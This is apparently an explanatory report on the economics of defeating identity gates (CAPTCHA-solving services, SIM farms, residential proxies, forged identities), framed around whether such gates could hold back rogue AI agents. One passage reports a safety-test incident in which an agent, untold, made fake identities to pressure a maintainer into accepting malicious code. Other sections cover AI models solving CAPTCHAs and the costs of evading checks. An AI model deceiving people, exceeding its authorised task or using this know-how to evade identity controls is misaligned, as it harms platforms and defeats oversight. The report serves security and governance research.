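# Markets for defeating identity gates: account farms, CAPTCHA solving, SIM farms and residential proxies, and what they imply for rogue AI agents

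## Identity gates and the cost of passing them

An identity gate is a check that a person or program must pass before opening an account, buying a service or sending traffic. Websites, phone companies, banks and cloud providers use these gates to keep out spammers, fraudsters and customers they have already banned. Each common kind of gate has an industry that sells ways past it, often openly and at posted prices. Those prices give a rough measure of how much protection a gate provides, and against whom. This matters more now that researchers propose identity gates as a defence against AI systems that escape their operators' control.

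When a small trader opens a webmail account, the provider may show a picture puzzle to check that the trader is human, text a code to a mobile phone and look up where on the internet the request came from. If the trader later adds a way to take payments, the provider may also request a passport and a photograph of the trader's face. Few services run every check on everyone. *Re: CAPTCHAs*, a study of the puzzle-solving business by Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), reports that in 2010 Google sent text-message challenges only to visitors who had solved a puzzle and then crossed some threshold, such as several sign-ups from one internet address.

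### The gates and the markets around them

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Older ones show distorted letters; many newer ones run in the background and score the visitor's behaviour. A CAPTCHA-solving service returns solved CAPTCHAs for a fee, using paid workers, software or both. Paid workers defeat the test because it checks only that a human is present, not that this human is the one who wants the account. Motoyama and colleagues, who bought from these services and also signed up as workers, found retail prices as low as $1 per thousand solutions in 2010.

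In SMS verification, a user shows control of a phone number by entering a code texted to it. The check relies on numbers costing money and on most people having only one or two. A SIM farm is a bank of devices holding many SIM cards that sends or receives messages in bulk. It undermines both assumptions because its operator can sell the use of one number repeatedly. A single card can serve hundreds of platforms, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), which announced a price index for this market. Vendors recover the cost of the card by selling verifications for popular apps and make their profit on the rest. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), which proposes digital proof that an account holder is a real person, concludes that phone numbers and email addresses are too plentiful to show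 that two accounts belong to different people.

A website can also screen visitors by IP address, the number to which it sends its reply. It can block addresses with a bad history or distrust those that belong to data centres. In 2010, many forums blacklisted an address after five to seven failed CAPTCHAs. A residential proxy is a service that relays a customer's traffic through a device on a household's internet connection, called the exit node, so that the traffic appears to come from that home. A site that blocks the address may also block the family that lives there. The Cambridge researchers found that some phone-verification vendors also disguise the origin of web traffic, by routing it through mobile networks.

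Legal identity is the most demanding gate. Before providing a service, banks run "know your customer" (KYC) checks, usually of a person's documents or face, or of company records. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the American version, under which a bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. For a company, the bank may need a list of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. To pass these checks, sellers offer forged documents and identity renters, who are real people paid to let someone else use their name, documents, face or account. Banks usually call them money mules. Their documents are genuine and their faces match, so a document check finds nothing false.

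A buyer who does not want to deal with each gate separately can go to an account farm, which creates or collects accounts in bulk and sells or rents them with the gates already passed.

### Rogue AI agents

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own in the world, outside the control of its developer or any authorised operator. This definition excludes people using AI to commit fraud, which is a bigger and better documented problem. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting rogue agents from public traces, makes the same distinction between malicious use, where the threat actor is a person using AI as a tool, and loss of control, where the system acts outside human direction.

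Other definitions are narrower. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) adds that a rogue AI pursues its own goals. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that runs outside human control for a weekend until somebody finds the server and shuts it down is rogue, but it would not meet that definition.

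Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody had confirmed a real-world case of loss of control. A month later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident that resembled one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking skill in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created several fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters, and it is unclear how far the agent believed it was acting in the real world. The agent went beyond its authorised task, but it never broke out of its test environment, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.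 The incident still shows that a current model can create fake identities when a task seems to call for them.

Intuitively, identity gates should hinder a rogue AI agent, because they seem to require just what it lacks. An agent no longer hosted by any developer needs computing power, money to pay for it and accounts to act through, but it has no passport, phone or home connection. Adler and colleagues add that AI is becoming harder to tell apart from people online and cheaper to run in large numbers, which weakens the older defence of spotting bots.

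Some proposals would gate access to computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have cloud providers verify customers and refuse unverified ones above a set level of use. Others would gate the agent itself. Under the scheme in *How to Count AIs* (2026), an agent taking economically significant actions would carry a registration credential, which businesses would check much as banks check customers.

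Both kinds have gaps that their proponents and reviewers acknowledge. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by one cloud provider can split the work among several providers or countries. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes admitting only registered agents, but says its rules would contain self-copying agents only inside the "governed economy". Thieves could also steal agent IDs, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), and might then sell them alongside the older credentials. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it is too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents will work at scale.

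In the year to July 2025, the average SMS verification on a British number cost $0.10. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) is more optimistic about existing gates, arguing that today's authentication rules force people who run bot farms to "go to great lengths" to create untraceable accounts. Market prices like the one for SMS verification offer a way to check that claim.

### A gate as a price

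Some sites charge for each account, which makes it expensive to run thousands of them. Adler and colleagues object that such fees burden poorer users most and are too low to stop the most profitable abuse. The same reasoning applies to gates that charge nothing, such as CAPTCHAs, because if somebody sells a way past one, an abuser who buys it is in effect paying a fee to a third party.

Motoyama and colleagues set out this view in 2010. A CAPTCHA, they argued, reduces an attacker's expected profit by the cost of solving it, and it has succeeded if the attacker's revenue cannot cover that cost. Their example was email spam. At $1 per thousand solutions, each new account costs a tenth of a cent in CAPTCHAs. An earlier study had put the revenue from pharmaceutical spam at roughly $0.00001 per message. So an account breaks even after about 100 messages, and a provider that reliably shuts spam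 accounts down before the hundredth message has made them a losing business. (The authors warned that the revenue figure was a single data point, from a different method of sending spam.)

A general version needs four quantities. Let p be the price of an identity, s the share of purchases that work, L the number of days a working identity lasts on average, and v what it is worth to the buyer per day, after the buyer's other expenses. Getting one identity that works takes 1/s purchases on average, which costs p/s. Spread over L days, that gives

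effective cost = p / (s × L)

in dollars per day. The gate deters a buyer only when this exceeds v.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an account costs $0.50, half of purchased accounts work, and a working account lasts ten days. The effective cost is 0.50 / (0.5 × 10), or $0.10 a day. A spammer who earns $0.02 a day from each account would spend an average of $1.00 to get a working one and make $0.20 before it stopped working, so the spammer would not buy. Someone who earns $50 a day from an account would make $500 for the same $1.00.

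Strengthening the gate has limited effect on the second buyer. The price would have to rise from $0.50 to more than $250 before the purchase became unprofitable. To achieve the same result through bans alone, the provider would have to close the account within about half an hour. The spammer was already priced out at anything above $0.10. Most changes a site can realistically make to p, s or L fall between the two buyers' break-even points, so they affect neither decision.

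Low-value bulk abuse, such as spam, fake followers and scripted sign-ups for promotional credit, earns a little from each of very many accounts, while high-value use earns a lot from one or a few. A fraudster, for example, may need only a single convincing account to reach a single victim. Motoyama and colleagues thought CAPTCHAs alone might be enough to protect a low-traffic blog, but that for well-motivated adversaries they were "an acceptable cost of doing business". Gates also concentrate the trade among those who earn the most from each account. The operator of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that five to ten of his thousands of customers generated 75% of his traffic.

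The two kinds of buyer also differ in how visible they are. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a paper on detecting fraud rings, models abuse as a business with fixed costs (scripts, devices, proxies) and a further cost for each account. Such a business has to run thousands of accounts to cover its fixed costs. Because the same scripts run all the accounts, they behave alike, which gives defenders a pattern to look for. In the formula, scale therefore shortens L. A buyer who needs one account leaves no such pattern and doesn't have to build anything, because the sellers have already paid the fixed costs and recover a small part of them from each sale.

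The share of purchases that work, s, is often overlooked. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, purchases from one large provider worked 21% of the time and purchases from another over 90%. A buyer who pays for failures needs nearly five purchases from the first provider to get one that works and about one from the second, so at the same list price a working verification from the first costs about four times as much. Where a sign-up has several gates, p is the total price of passing them and s is the chance that everything works together, which falls with each gate added.

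### What a price leaves out

A posted price doesn't show how many units are for sale. Motoyama and colleagues reported, anecdotally, that once Google began using text-message checks, Gmail accounts went from about $8 per thousand to being "hard to come by at any price". Such a shortage hurts bulk abusers first, because someone who needs one account can outbid someone who needs ten thousand. The Cambridge index helps by recording vendors' listed stock as well as their prices, but the stock figures are the vendors' own claims.

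The formula also omits the risk of being traced. Buying an identity creates a payment, a record on the seller's server and a link between the buyer and whatever the account later does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each purchase in the example carried a 1% chance of being exposed and losing $10,000. The expected loss of $100, added to the $0.50 price, would raise the effective cost from $0.10 to about $20 a day. At a 2.5% chance, the cost would pass $50 a day, and the high-value buyer would drop out too. Small changes in the odds of getting caught can matter far more than large changes in price, at least for buyers with something to lose. Trying to hide can also attract attention. In the AISI test, the first alert came from traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where a connection originates.

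Finally, sellers cheat, and their customers have little recourse. A vendor can sell one account to two people, reclaim it after the sale or disappear with a deposit. Buyers can account for this in the formula with a lower s or a shorter L, but new buyers learn those values only by losing money. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, noted that some platforms ban the IP address behind a failed registration, so a bad phone number can also lose the buyer a good IP address.

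## Paying people and software to solve CAPTCHAs

Solved CAPTCHAs are the cheapest product in these markets and the one researchers have studied longest. Motoyama and colleagues took part in the trade as buyers and workers, and also interviewed the owner of a solving service, whom they call Mr. E.

### Who keeps the money

A typical sale in 2010 involved four parties. The customer ran GYC Automator, a program that opened webmail accounts in bulk. When Google showed the program a CAPTCHA, the program sent the image to DeCaptcher, a retailer charging $2 per thousand. DeCaptcher passed the image to PixProfit, an affiliated labour broker, which showed it to a worker on its website and credited the worker at $1 per thousand. The typed answer went back along the same route. Workers received half the retail price, and the retailer and broker kept the rest, less running costs.

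Mr. E left even less for labour. About 50% of his revenue was profit and roughly 10% went on servers and bandwidth, so workers and software partners shared the remaining 40%. (The researchers could not check his books, but his service performed as he described when they tested it.)

The software partners were makers of spam tools who built a particular retailer into their product and took a cut. They brought Mr. E most of his revenue. The arrangement let some retailers charge far more than the going rate of $1 to $2 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Two services tied to a blog-spamming tool charged about $7, and the one tied to GYC Automator charged over $20. Then an independent programmer wrote an add-on that connected GYC Automator to DeCaptcher and reduced users' costs by more than a factor of ten.

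Retailers also seem to have kept the extra money from harder puzzles. In December 2009 Microsoft began using Asirra, a CAPTCHA in which visitors pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs. Five weeks later DeCaptcher was selling Asirra solutions for $4 per thousand, double its base price, but as far as the researchers could tell, the workers' pay did not double. The solutions were correct 46.5% of the time and took a median of 39 seconds.

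### What buyers and workers got in 2010

From September 2009 to February 2010, the researchers sent a CAPTCHA every five minutes to each of eight retailers, whose prices ran from $1 to $20 per thousand. The puzzles came from 25 popular websites and from reCaptcha, a service that supplies CAPTCHAs to other sites. With no answer key, the researchers treated the most common answer as correct. A manual check of about a thousand puzzles suggested that the most common answer was wrong around 8% of the time.

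Seven of the eight services answered correctly 86–89% of the time. The median answer took 14 seconds and three-quarters arrived within 20, quickly enough for most sites' time limits. More expensive services were not much more accurate. The $20 service had a median error rate of 11%, compared with 12–13% for the two $1 services, and the least accurate service charged $6.50. Accuracy depended more on the puzzle. Workers got PayPal's CAPTCHAs wrong about 5% of the time and those of Youku, a Chinese video site, 57% of the time, possibly because they rarely saw Youku's. Two of the services shut down during the study, which the researchers attributed to cheaper competitors.

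To measure capacity, the researchers flooded the services with puzzles. The largest, Antigate, solved 27 to 41 per second without reaching its limit, which implies at least 400 to 500 people at work. Two others solved about 15 per second, which implies 130 to 200 workers each. Buyers could also bid for priority when workers were scarce. At 5 p.m. US Pacific time, raising the bid at DeCaptcher from $2 to $5 per thousand puzzles increased the rate from 8 per second to 18. The study estimated the industry's capacity to be on the order of a million puzzles a day.

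The researchers joined PixProfit and Kolotibablo, the broker behind Antigate, as workers. To avoid solving CAPTCHAs for spammers themselves, they paid the same service to solve each one they were given. Kolotibablo paid workers from $0.50 to a little over $0.75 per thousand, depending on how much they had done. The top 100 earners it listed averaged $106.31 a month at the start of December 2009. A month later, after Kolotibablo cut its bonuses, the average had fallen to $47.32. The researchers compared these sums to the wages of low-paid textile workers in Asia.

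To estimate where the workers were, the researchers made CAPTCHAs out of number words in 21 languages and tested which ones each service could solve. Several services did about as well in Chinese as in English. The researchers also used CAPTCHAs that required workers to type the current time, and 78% of the 1,583 usable answers matched the time zone that China uses.

Cheap labour explains the fall in prices. In 2006, people answering a job advertisement for CAPTCHA solvers bid about $10 per thousand, and some advertisers still paid that much in 2007. Typical offers were down to $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and $0.75 in 2010, as employers moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. (The often-quoted drop from $10 to $1 compares a wage in 2006 with a retail price in 2010. Wages alone fell slightly further.)

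By January 2012, Antigate was charging customers $0.70 to $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and Kolotibablo was offering workers $0.35 to $1 per thousand (Krebs on Security, 2012). A worker who solved six a minute for eight hours would finish 2,880 and earn about $1 to $2.88.

At those prices, even free labour was hardly worth using. According to one often-repeated story, spammers got CAPTCHAs solved by visitors to pornography sites, who had to complete one before seeing a picture. Stefan Savage, a co-author of the 2010 study, estimated in the comments under the article that a million solutions a day would be worth about $1,000, while the site's owner could sell the same million visits for $2,000 or more without irritating its users.

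### Why software could not compete in 2010

Software that read distorted letters already existed, and each extra solution cost almost nothing. Motoyama and colleagues asked how much use such a program would need before it was cheaper than hiring people. They assumed that a solver for a new type of CAPTCHA cost $10,000 to develop and was right 30% of the time, and that human labour cost $0.50 per thousand CAPTCHAs.

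Each correct answer from the software saves $0.0005 in wages, so recovering $10,000 takes 20 million correct answers. At 30% accuracy, that means about 67 million attempts (the paper says "over 65 million"). More generally, let F be the development cost, a the accuracy, w the price of a correct human answer and c the cost of each software attempt. The number of attempts needed is

N = F / (a × w − c)

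and the 2010 version sets c to zero.

Attackers might manage sixty-seven million attempts if the puzzle stayed the same, but it changed. In most security contests, the attacker keeps making new things, such as viruses, and the defender has to recognise them. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, because a website can easily change its puzzle and the attacker then has the harder task of recognising the new one. Low accuracy also exposes the attacker, because a site can infer from a sudden rise in failed attempts that somebody is using software.

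One program written to defeat reCaptcha solved 18% of the puzzles in use in late 2009. A blogger reported it on 15 December 2009, and by 24 January 2010 reCaptcha had switched to a new design that the program had not been updated to solve. At a million puzzles a day, the entire industry would have needed about three weeks to produce 20 million correct answers, even if every customer had wanted the same puzzle. Mr. E had also tried software and called it "a big waste of time". Even Xrumer, a forum-spamming program known for its built-in solvers, added support for two human services in 2009.

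From this evidence, the researchers concluded that a conscientious defender had "largely won the war" against software, but that a technological breakthrough could reverse the result.

### What the customers want

Over the next decade, most large sites stopped making their own CAPTCHAs and began renting them from specialists such as Google or Arkose Labs. From 2013, Google and then others introduced behavioural CAPTCHAs, which record how a visitor acts on the page and may or may not include a puzzle. A solving service must tell its workers which page a behavioural CAPTCHA protects, so researchers could see what the service's customers were trying to do.

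For *C-FRAME* (2024), Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues posed as workers at two solving services, 2Captcha and 9kw. Their system altered each request so that the puzzle failed to load, which let them record the target without helping the attack. Over 92 days in 2023, four worker accounts logged 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 sites. Three analysts then sorted the attacks on the 361 organisations targeted by at least five requests into 34 types, in four categories.

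| Group | Typical aims | Requests | Share of classified requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and scams | Bulk accounts on social media, games, dating and email services | 327,242 | 79% |
| Abuse | Pirated downloads, free trials, travel sites, cryptocurrency giveaways | 66,549 | 16% |
| Grey or benign | Copying public records, prices and company data | 9,892 | 2% |
| Fraud | Fake music streams, ticket touting, logins with stolen details | 8,084 | 2% |

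More than half of all requests targeted Twitter, mostly to open accounts. Smaller groups of requests coincided with events or deadlines. About 90 targeted a Brazilian ticket seller on 22 June 2023, as Taylor Swift tickets went on sale, and more than 500 came in July for Coldplay's European concerts. Others sought Spanish visa appointments, British driving tests and, just before claim deadlines, payouts from class-action settlements. Another 7,064 requests were for court, tax and licensing records on 79 government sites. Such requests are a nuisance for the sites but often legal.

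These counts measure how many puzzles each kind of customer needs, which is a poor guide to the money at stake. Somebody opening 50,000 Twitter accounts appears 50,000 times, while a fraudster who wants one login may appear once, so fraud could be a serious problem even if it makes up a small share of requests. The analysts inferred motives mostly from web addresses, though they agreed closely with each other (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Nguyen and colleagues could not tell how many attacks succeeded, and a site may still catch an account after it has passed the CAPTCHA.

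### Prices since 2010, and a software-only seller

Nguyen and colleagues found services charging about $1 to $4 per thousand for behavioural CAPTCHAs and remarked that the economics had hardly changed since 2010. *How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared five retailers the year before and found a similar range. The newest price list, in *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, July 2026), covers seven services.

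The table combines these with the older figures. All prices are in US dollars per thousand CAPTCHAs.

| Date | Worker's pay | Retail price of human solving |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | up to $10 | no figure |
| 2010 | $0.50–$1 | $1–$20, commonly $2 |
| January 2012 (one service) | $0.35–$1 | $0.70–$1 |
| 2023, distorted text | $0.26 | $0.60–$1.39 |
| 2023, image and behavioural | $1 for images | $0.95–$3.99 |
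| July 2026, three services | no figure | $1.45–$5 |

The last row covers the three services on the 2026 list that advertised all-human solving in 2023, but they may have started using some software since. Even so, a thousand solutions cost a few dollars at most, and workers' pay for image puzzles was no higher in 2023 than the best rates of 2010.

One retailer in the 2023 comparison, CapSolver, advertised that it used no people. Jin and colleagues tested each service every five minutes for a day and believed the claim, because CapSolver was usually the fastest and most consistent. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on most CAPTCHA types, while the human services often reached 90%. CapSolver was also cheaper. For hCaptcha, a widely used brand, it charged $0.60 per thousand solutions, and the others charged at least $1.79. Raising hCaptcha's difficulty setting made little difference to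 any service's speed or success.

So solving CAPTCHAs with software had become a business by 2023, 13 years after Mr. E gave up on it. The move to rented CAPTCHAs may have helped. The formula is the same, but a solver built for one supplier's puzzle works on every site that uses that supplier, so N is spread over a much bigger market and millions of uses are easier to reach.

### AI models on current puzzles

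CapSolver's software still had to follow the suppliers' designs, but a general AI model might not, because it can look at an unfamiliar picture and reason about it. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Halligan, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Halligan solved 1,577 of 2,600 puzzles (60.7%) across 26 types, with no training on any of them. It took a median of about 5 seconds to work out a puzzle and another 6 to carry out the solution, which is within the range for people. More than a quarter of its failures were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels off.

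They also signed up Halligan, an AI system, for 30 days as a worker at 2Captcha, which pays people to solve CAPTCHAs. It did the job reasonably well. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* reports that it solved 70.6% of the puzzles that were new to it, even though the original test had not included most of the types it met. But its success rate fell by 15 to 50 percentage points when researchers added visual noise or advertising banners, according to *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026).

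Later results depend heavily on which puzzles the researchers chose. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) describes smaller, specially trained models that did slightly better on average than Halligan on Halligan's own set of 26 puzzle types. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash had mixed results on the same set. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a different set of 225 puzzles and found that people solved 93.3% and the best AI agent 40.0%. *CaptchaAgent*, published in October 2026, reported only 46.8% on that set, but it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is well behind the current frontier.

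Newer models do better, but their performance is uneven. In *HLL* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score across ten families of interactive puzzles, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Opus still made mistakes when it had to click icons in order or rearrange a board. The best recent result on a widely deployed product is in *Robot Visions* (September 2026), where freely available models running on the researchers' own computer passed 92.6% of live reCAPTCHA sessions.

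New puzzles can still defeat these systems. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026), people solved 98.8% of the puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 5.9%. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Even puzzles that stop models don't stop paid workers. At 31 seconds each, a worker could solve about 930 in an eight-hour day. A broker would have to pay about $3.10 per thousand, or a third of a cent each, to match the $2.88 a day that the best-paid Kolotibablo worker might have made in 2012.

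A bulk operator whose solver fails 40% of the time leaves a visible trail of errors, but someone who needs only one account can try again. If attempts are independent, a solver with Halligan's 60.7% success rate has a 94% chance of passing within three tries, and even one with a 5.9% success rate has a 26% chance within five. These are upper estimates, because sites limit retries and failures are probably correlated. A model that misunderstands a puzzle once may well do so again. Still, CAPTCHAs are the one gate that a capable AI agent might pass without buying anything.

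### The break-even sum for a general model

With a general model, most of F in the 2010 calculation disappears, because an AI company has already paid to train the model for other purposes. The count also no longer restarts when a site changes its puzzle. But the attacker may have to pay for each attempt, which would make c greater than zero.

*COGNITION* (2025) criticizes most studies for reporting accuracy but neglecting time, retries and money, and this is true of the results above. If human solving costs $2 per thousand (w = $0.002) and the model has Halligan's accuracy of 60.7%, the formula implies that the model is cheaper than people only if c, the cost of an attempt, is less than 0.607 × $0.002, or about an eighth of a cent.

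Suppose, with invented costs, that an attempt costs $0.0005 and that adapting the model takes the same $10,000 as in 2010. Then N = 10,000 / (0.001214 − 0.0005), or about 14 million attempts. That is a fifth of the old figure, partly because the price of labour is higher here, and the attempts can be spread over every type of puzzle and over several years. At one cent per attempt, however, the denominator is negative and the model never recovers its cost. Attempts on hard puzzles cost well over a cent. Testing GPT-5.2 on the *Next-Gen* puzzles cost about $3,122, enough to buy some 624,000 human solutions at $5 per thousand.

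Models that run on the attacker's own computer avoid the fee. *Robot Visions* describes its solver as free to run, apart from storage and a negligible amount of electricity. But the solver averaged 81 seconds per session, so a computer handling one session at a time would get through about 1,070 a day and pass around 990. Paying people to solve that many would cost about $2. Even a modest computer would have to run many sessions at once to cover its cost.

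Human solving is therefore still cheaper for unusual puzzles, and software is probably cheaper for common ones, as CapSolver's 2023 prices suggest. This makes little difference to a defender, because attackers can buy whichever is cheaper, and human solving costs only a fraction of a cent even where software fails.

### From puzzles to background scores

CAPTCHA suppliers have responded in two ways. hCaptcha says its puzzles "evolve in lockstep" with AI, according to United Nations University's *captchas losing ground to ai*. Google and the internet company Cloudflare have moved towards checks with no puzzle, which also saves ordinary users time. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 monitors visitors in the background and gives the site a score between 0 and 1, and the site decides how to handle low scores.

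Scoring is now the more common approach. Ousat and colleagues crawled the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites and found one of the four main products on 35,786 of them. reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of those. (Many sites put their checks on sign-up pages, which the crawl did not reach, so the true number of deployments is higher.)

On test sites the researchers built, the seven solving services passed the puzzle-based checks 100% of the time but passed reCAPTCHA v3 only 23% of the time on average. If buyers pay for failed attempts, a price of $2 per thousand attempts works out to about $8.70 per thousand successes. That is about four times as much but still less than a cent each, so only a bulk buyer would notice the increase.

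A low score also creates demand for accounts with a believable history, which a puzzle-solver can't supply. Ousat and colleagues found that the reCAPTCHA result depended strongly on the visitor's browser and account, and that once these were trusted, the check added no measurable cost to each further attempt. Such accounts take longer to produce than the ten seconds of a person's attention sold in the 2010 market, and other sellers already stock them.

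## Phone-number verification and SIM farms

Most online platforms won't open an account until the user enters a code from a text message. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues call the trade in these codes a cornerstone of the market for fake accounts and fake engagement. The article also introduced the Cambridge price index.

### Why sites ask for a number

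Platforms treat control of a phone number as a rough guarantee of one account per person because smartphones are personal devices that people keep within reach, according to *SMS PVA*, a 2022 report by Dong, Flores and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro. Instagram has said that phone verification prevents fake accounts and lets users recover lost ones, according to a summary on the technology site Slashdot.

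Fraudsters also exploit the fact that sites pay for every text they send. In a scheme known as SMS pumping, they request codes in bulk for phone numbers that bots control. This costs companies around $8.5 billion a year by industry estimates, according to Help Net Security's *Messaging fraud trends point to smarter attacks, stronger blocking* (2026).

Many sites check the number only once, when the account opens, and send later confirmations by email or through the app. A buyer therefore needs the number for only a few minutes, which is why vendors can sell single verification codes instead of phones.

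### What a SIM farm consists of

In the 2000s, sellers bought verification codes from ordinary phone users for a small fee, or connected several cheap handsets to a computer. In the 2010s they moved to SIM banks (also called SIM boxes), which hold 20 to 300 cards each. Each card looks like a separate phone to the computer. The biggest farms have thousands of cards.

Software handles the sales. At the service that Dong and colleagues studied, a customer chose a platform and, optionally, a country, and the system reserved a number for five minutes. When the platform's text arrived, the system extracted the code and passed it to the customer. It then stopped selling the number for that platform but kept it available for all the others.

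Other SIM farms send bulk texts through local SIM cards to avoid the fees that phone companies charge businesses. Help Net Security reports that these texts still made up a large share of the unauthorised messages that got past operators' filters in 2025, although machine-learning models were making most of the blocking decisions by the end of that year. Such filters are presumably less effective against farms that only receive verification codes, because those texts come from legitimate companies.

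From about 2018, some sellers used infected phones instead of SIM farms. Dong and colleagues at Trend Micro investigated ReceiveCode, a service that advertised numbers in more than 100 countries at prices that seemed too low to cover the cost of so many SIM cards. They traced the numbers to malware on Android phones, mostly budget models, and suspected that some phones had left the factory infected. The malware forwarded only the texts that a customer had ordered, so the phone's owner saw nothing unusual. Trend Micro's data showed about 47,000 infections in Indonesia and 16,000 in Russia.

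The owners of those phones paid for the handset, the SIM card and the connection, so the service could undercut any SIM farm. It could also offer numbers from countries where identity rules make it hard to buy SIM cards in bulk.

### How one card earns money many times

A SIM card can usually verify only one account per platform, so a vendor makes money by selling its number for use on as many platforms as possible. Malaysiakini's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025) gives index prices for Malaysian numbers on 23 December 2025. A verification cost $1.42 for WhatsApp, $0.80 for the delivery app Lalamove, $0.66 for Telegram, $0.18 for Facebook, $0.13 for TikTok, $0.08 for WeChat, $0.05 each for Google and X, and $0.01 for Discord.

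A vendor who sold one number once for each of those nine services would collect $3.38, over 60% of it from WhatsApp and Telegram. The index covers more than 500 services, so the vendor could sell the same number hundreds more times, mostly for a few cents each.

A vendor breaks even when the average price per sale equals the cost of the card, including its share of the equipment, divided by the number of times the vendor sells it. If a card costs $5 (an invented figure), the vendor must average 50 cents per sale over ten sales, but only 2.5 cents over 200.

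Other things being equal, each new site that adopts phone verification gives a SIM farm another product to sell and makes the check cheaper to pass on every other site.

### Physical and virtual numbers

Some vendors use virtual numbers instead of SIM cards. Businesses rent these numbers from cloud telephone companies or from firms that connect devices such as meters and trackers. The numbers have legitimate uses, cost little, and are easy to buy by the thousand.

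Virtual numbers are also easier for platforms to recognise. Anton Dek, the index's co-lead, says in the University of Cambridge announcement that they often carry metadata linking them to these providers, and that many platforms have learned to block them. A number on a physical SIM or an eSIM (a SIM built into the phone) comes from a conventional carrier and looks much like any other customer's.

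A virtual number costs its owner little but may not work. A physical SIM works more often, but the owner has to buy it, sometimes register it in somebody's name, and keep it running in a device. So where a platform refuses virtual numbers, the price of passing its check depends mainly on what SIM cards cost and how hard they are to get.

### How the Cambridge index measures prices

The index, COTSI, collects the listed price and stock for each combination of platform and country. Its *Science* article covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, with data from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025. The researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. They used four at a time and kept others in reserve.

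Based on the figures in COTSI's *Methodology*, the largest vendor drew about 44% of all visits to the 17 sites between March and May 2023, and the top three drew about 75%. The researchers left out the second largest because it was more expensive, aimed at retail customers and hid its prices behind a login. They also suspected two of the top ten of using virtual numbers and three of reselling other vendors' stock.

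Each average gives more weight to offers with more stock, so it reflects what is for sale, which may differ from what customers buy. The index records asking prices for a code, not what buyers paid or whether the code worked. Samuel Woolley of the University of Pittsburgh, who reviewed the article, considered the method sound, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*.

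Reuters identified the four vendors behind the data, including SMSActivate and SMSPVA. SMSPVA rejected the researchers' description of it as a grey-market business, saying it operated legally and served testers, marketers and people protecting their personal data.

The table gives average prices for the study year, in US dollars per verification.

| Country or platform | Average price |
|---|---|
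| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 |
| Telegram, all countries | $0.89 |
| Amazon, all countries | $0.12 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn, all countries | $0.11 |
| X and Instagram, all countries | $0.10 |
| Meta, Grindr and Shopify, all countries | $0.08 |

The Russian price is now historical, because vendors suspended sales of Russian numbers by September 2025 after a new law.

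*The SMS-Activate Shutdown*, a post on a competitor's blog, claims that SMSActivate went offline without notice on 22 December 2025 and kept its customers' balances. If so, the index has lost one of the four vendors behind its first year of data, and any price change it shows after that date could reflect a change of vendors.

### Why some countries cost more

The researchers attribute the differences between countries mainly to the price of a SIM card and the rules for buying one. Cards are expensive in Japan, and buyers must show proof of residency. Australia requires photo ID. In Türkiye cards are cheap, but registration is complicated and links the number to a passport, which raises the price of verification.

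Malaysia requires identification for every SIM and limits how many prepaid cards a person can hold, yet the average verification there cost $0.40 in December 2025, a twelfth of the Japanese price. Identity rules may work best where cards are also expensive, or where shops and phone companies enforce them strictly. The index alone can't separate the effects of identity rules, card prices and enforcement, because the three tend to occur together.

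High prices in one country also don't protect a platform that accepts numbers from anywhere. A buyer who wants a Facebook account and doesn't care which country it appears to come from can choose a British number over a more expensive Japanese one. Passing the platform's phone check therefore costs only as much as a number from the cheapest country it accepts. Sites that let people sign in with a Google or Apple account have a similar problem, because they rely on Google's or Apple's phone check.

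### Why some platforms cost more

Within a country, prices vary widely between platforms, which the global averages don't show. Reuters found that when the index launched, an American number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X. Roozenbeek suggested that numbers for messaging apps might cost more because the apps vet accounts more strictly, and described X as "quite lax compared to others".

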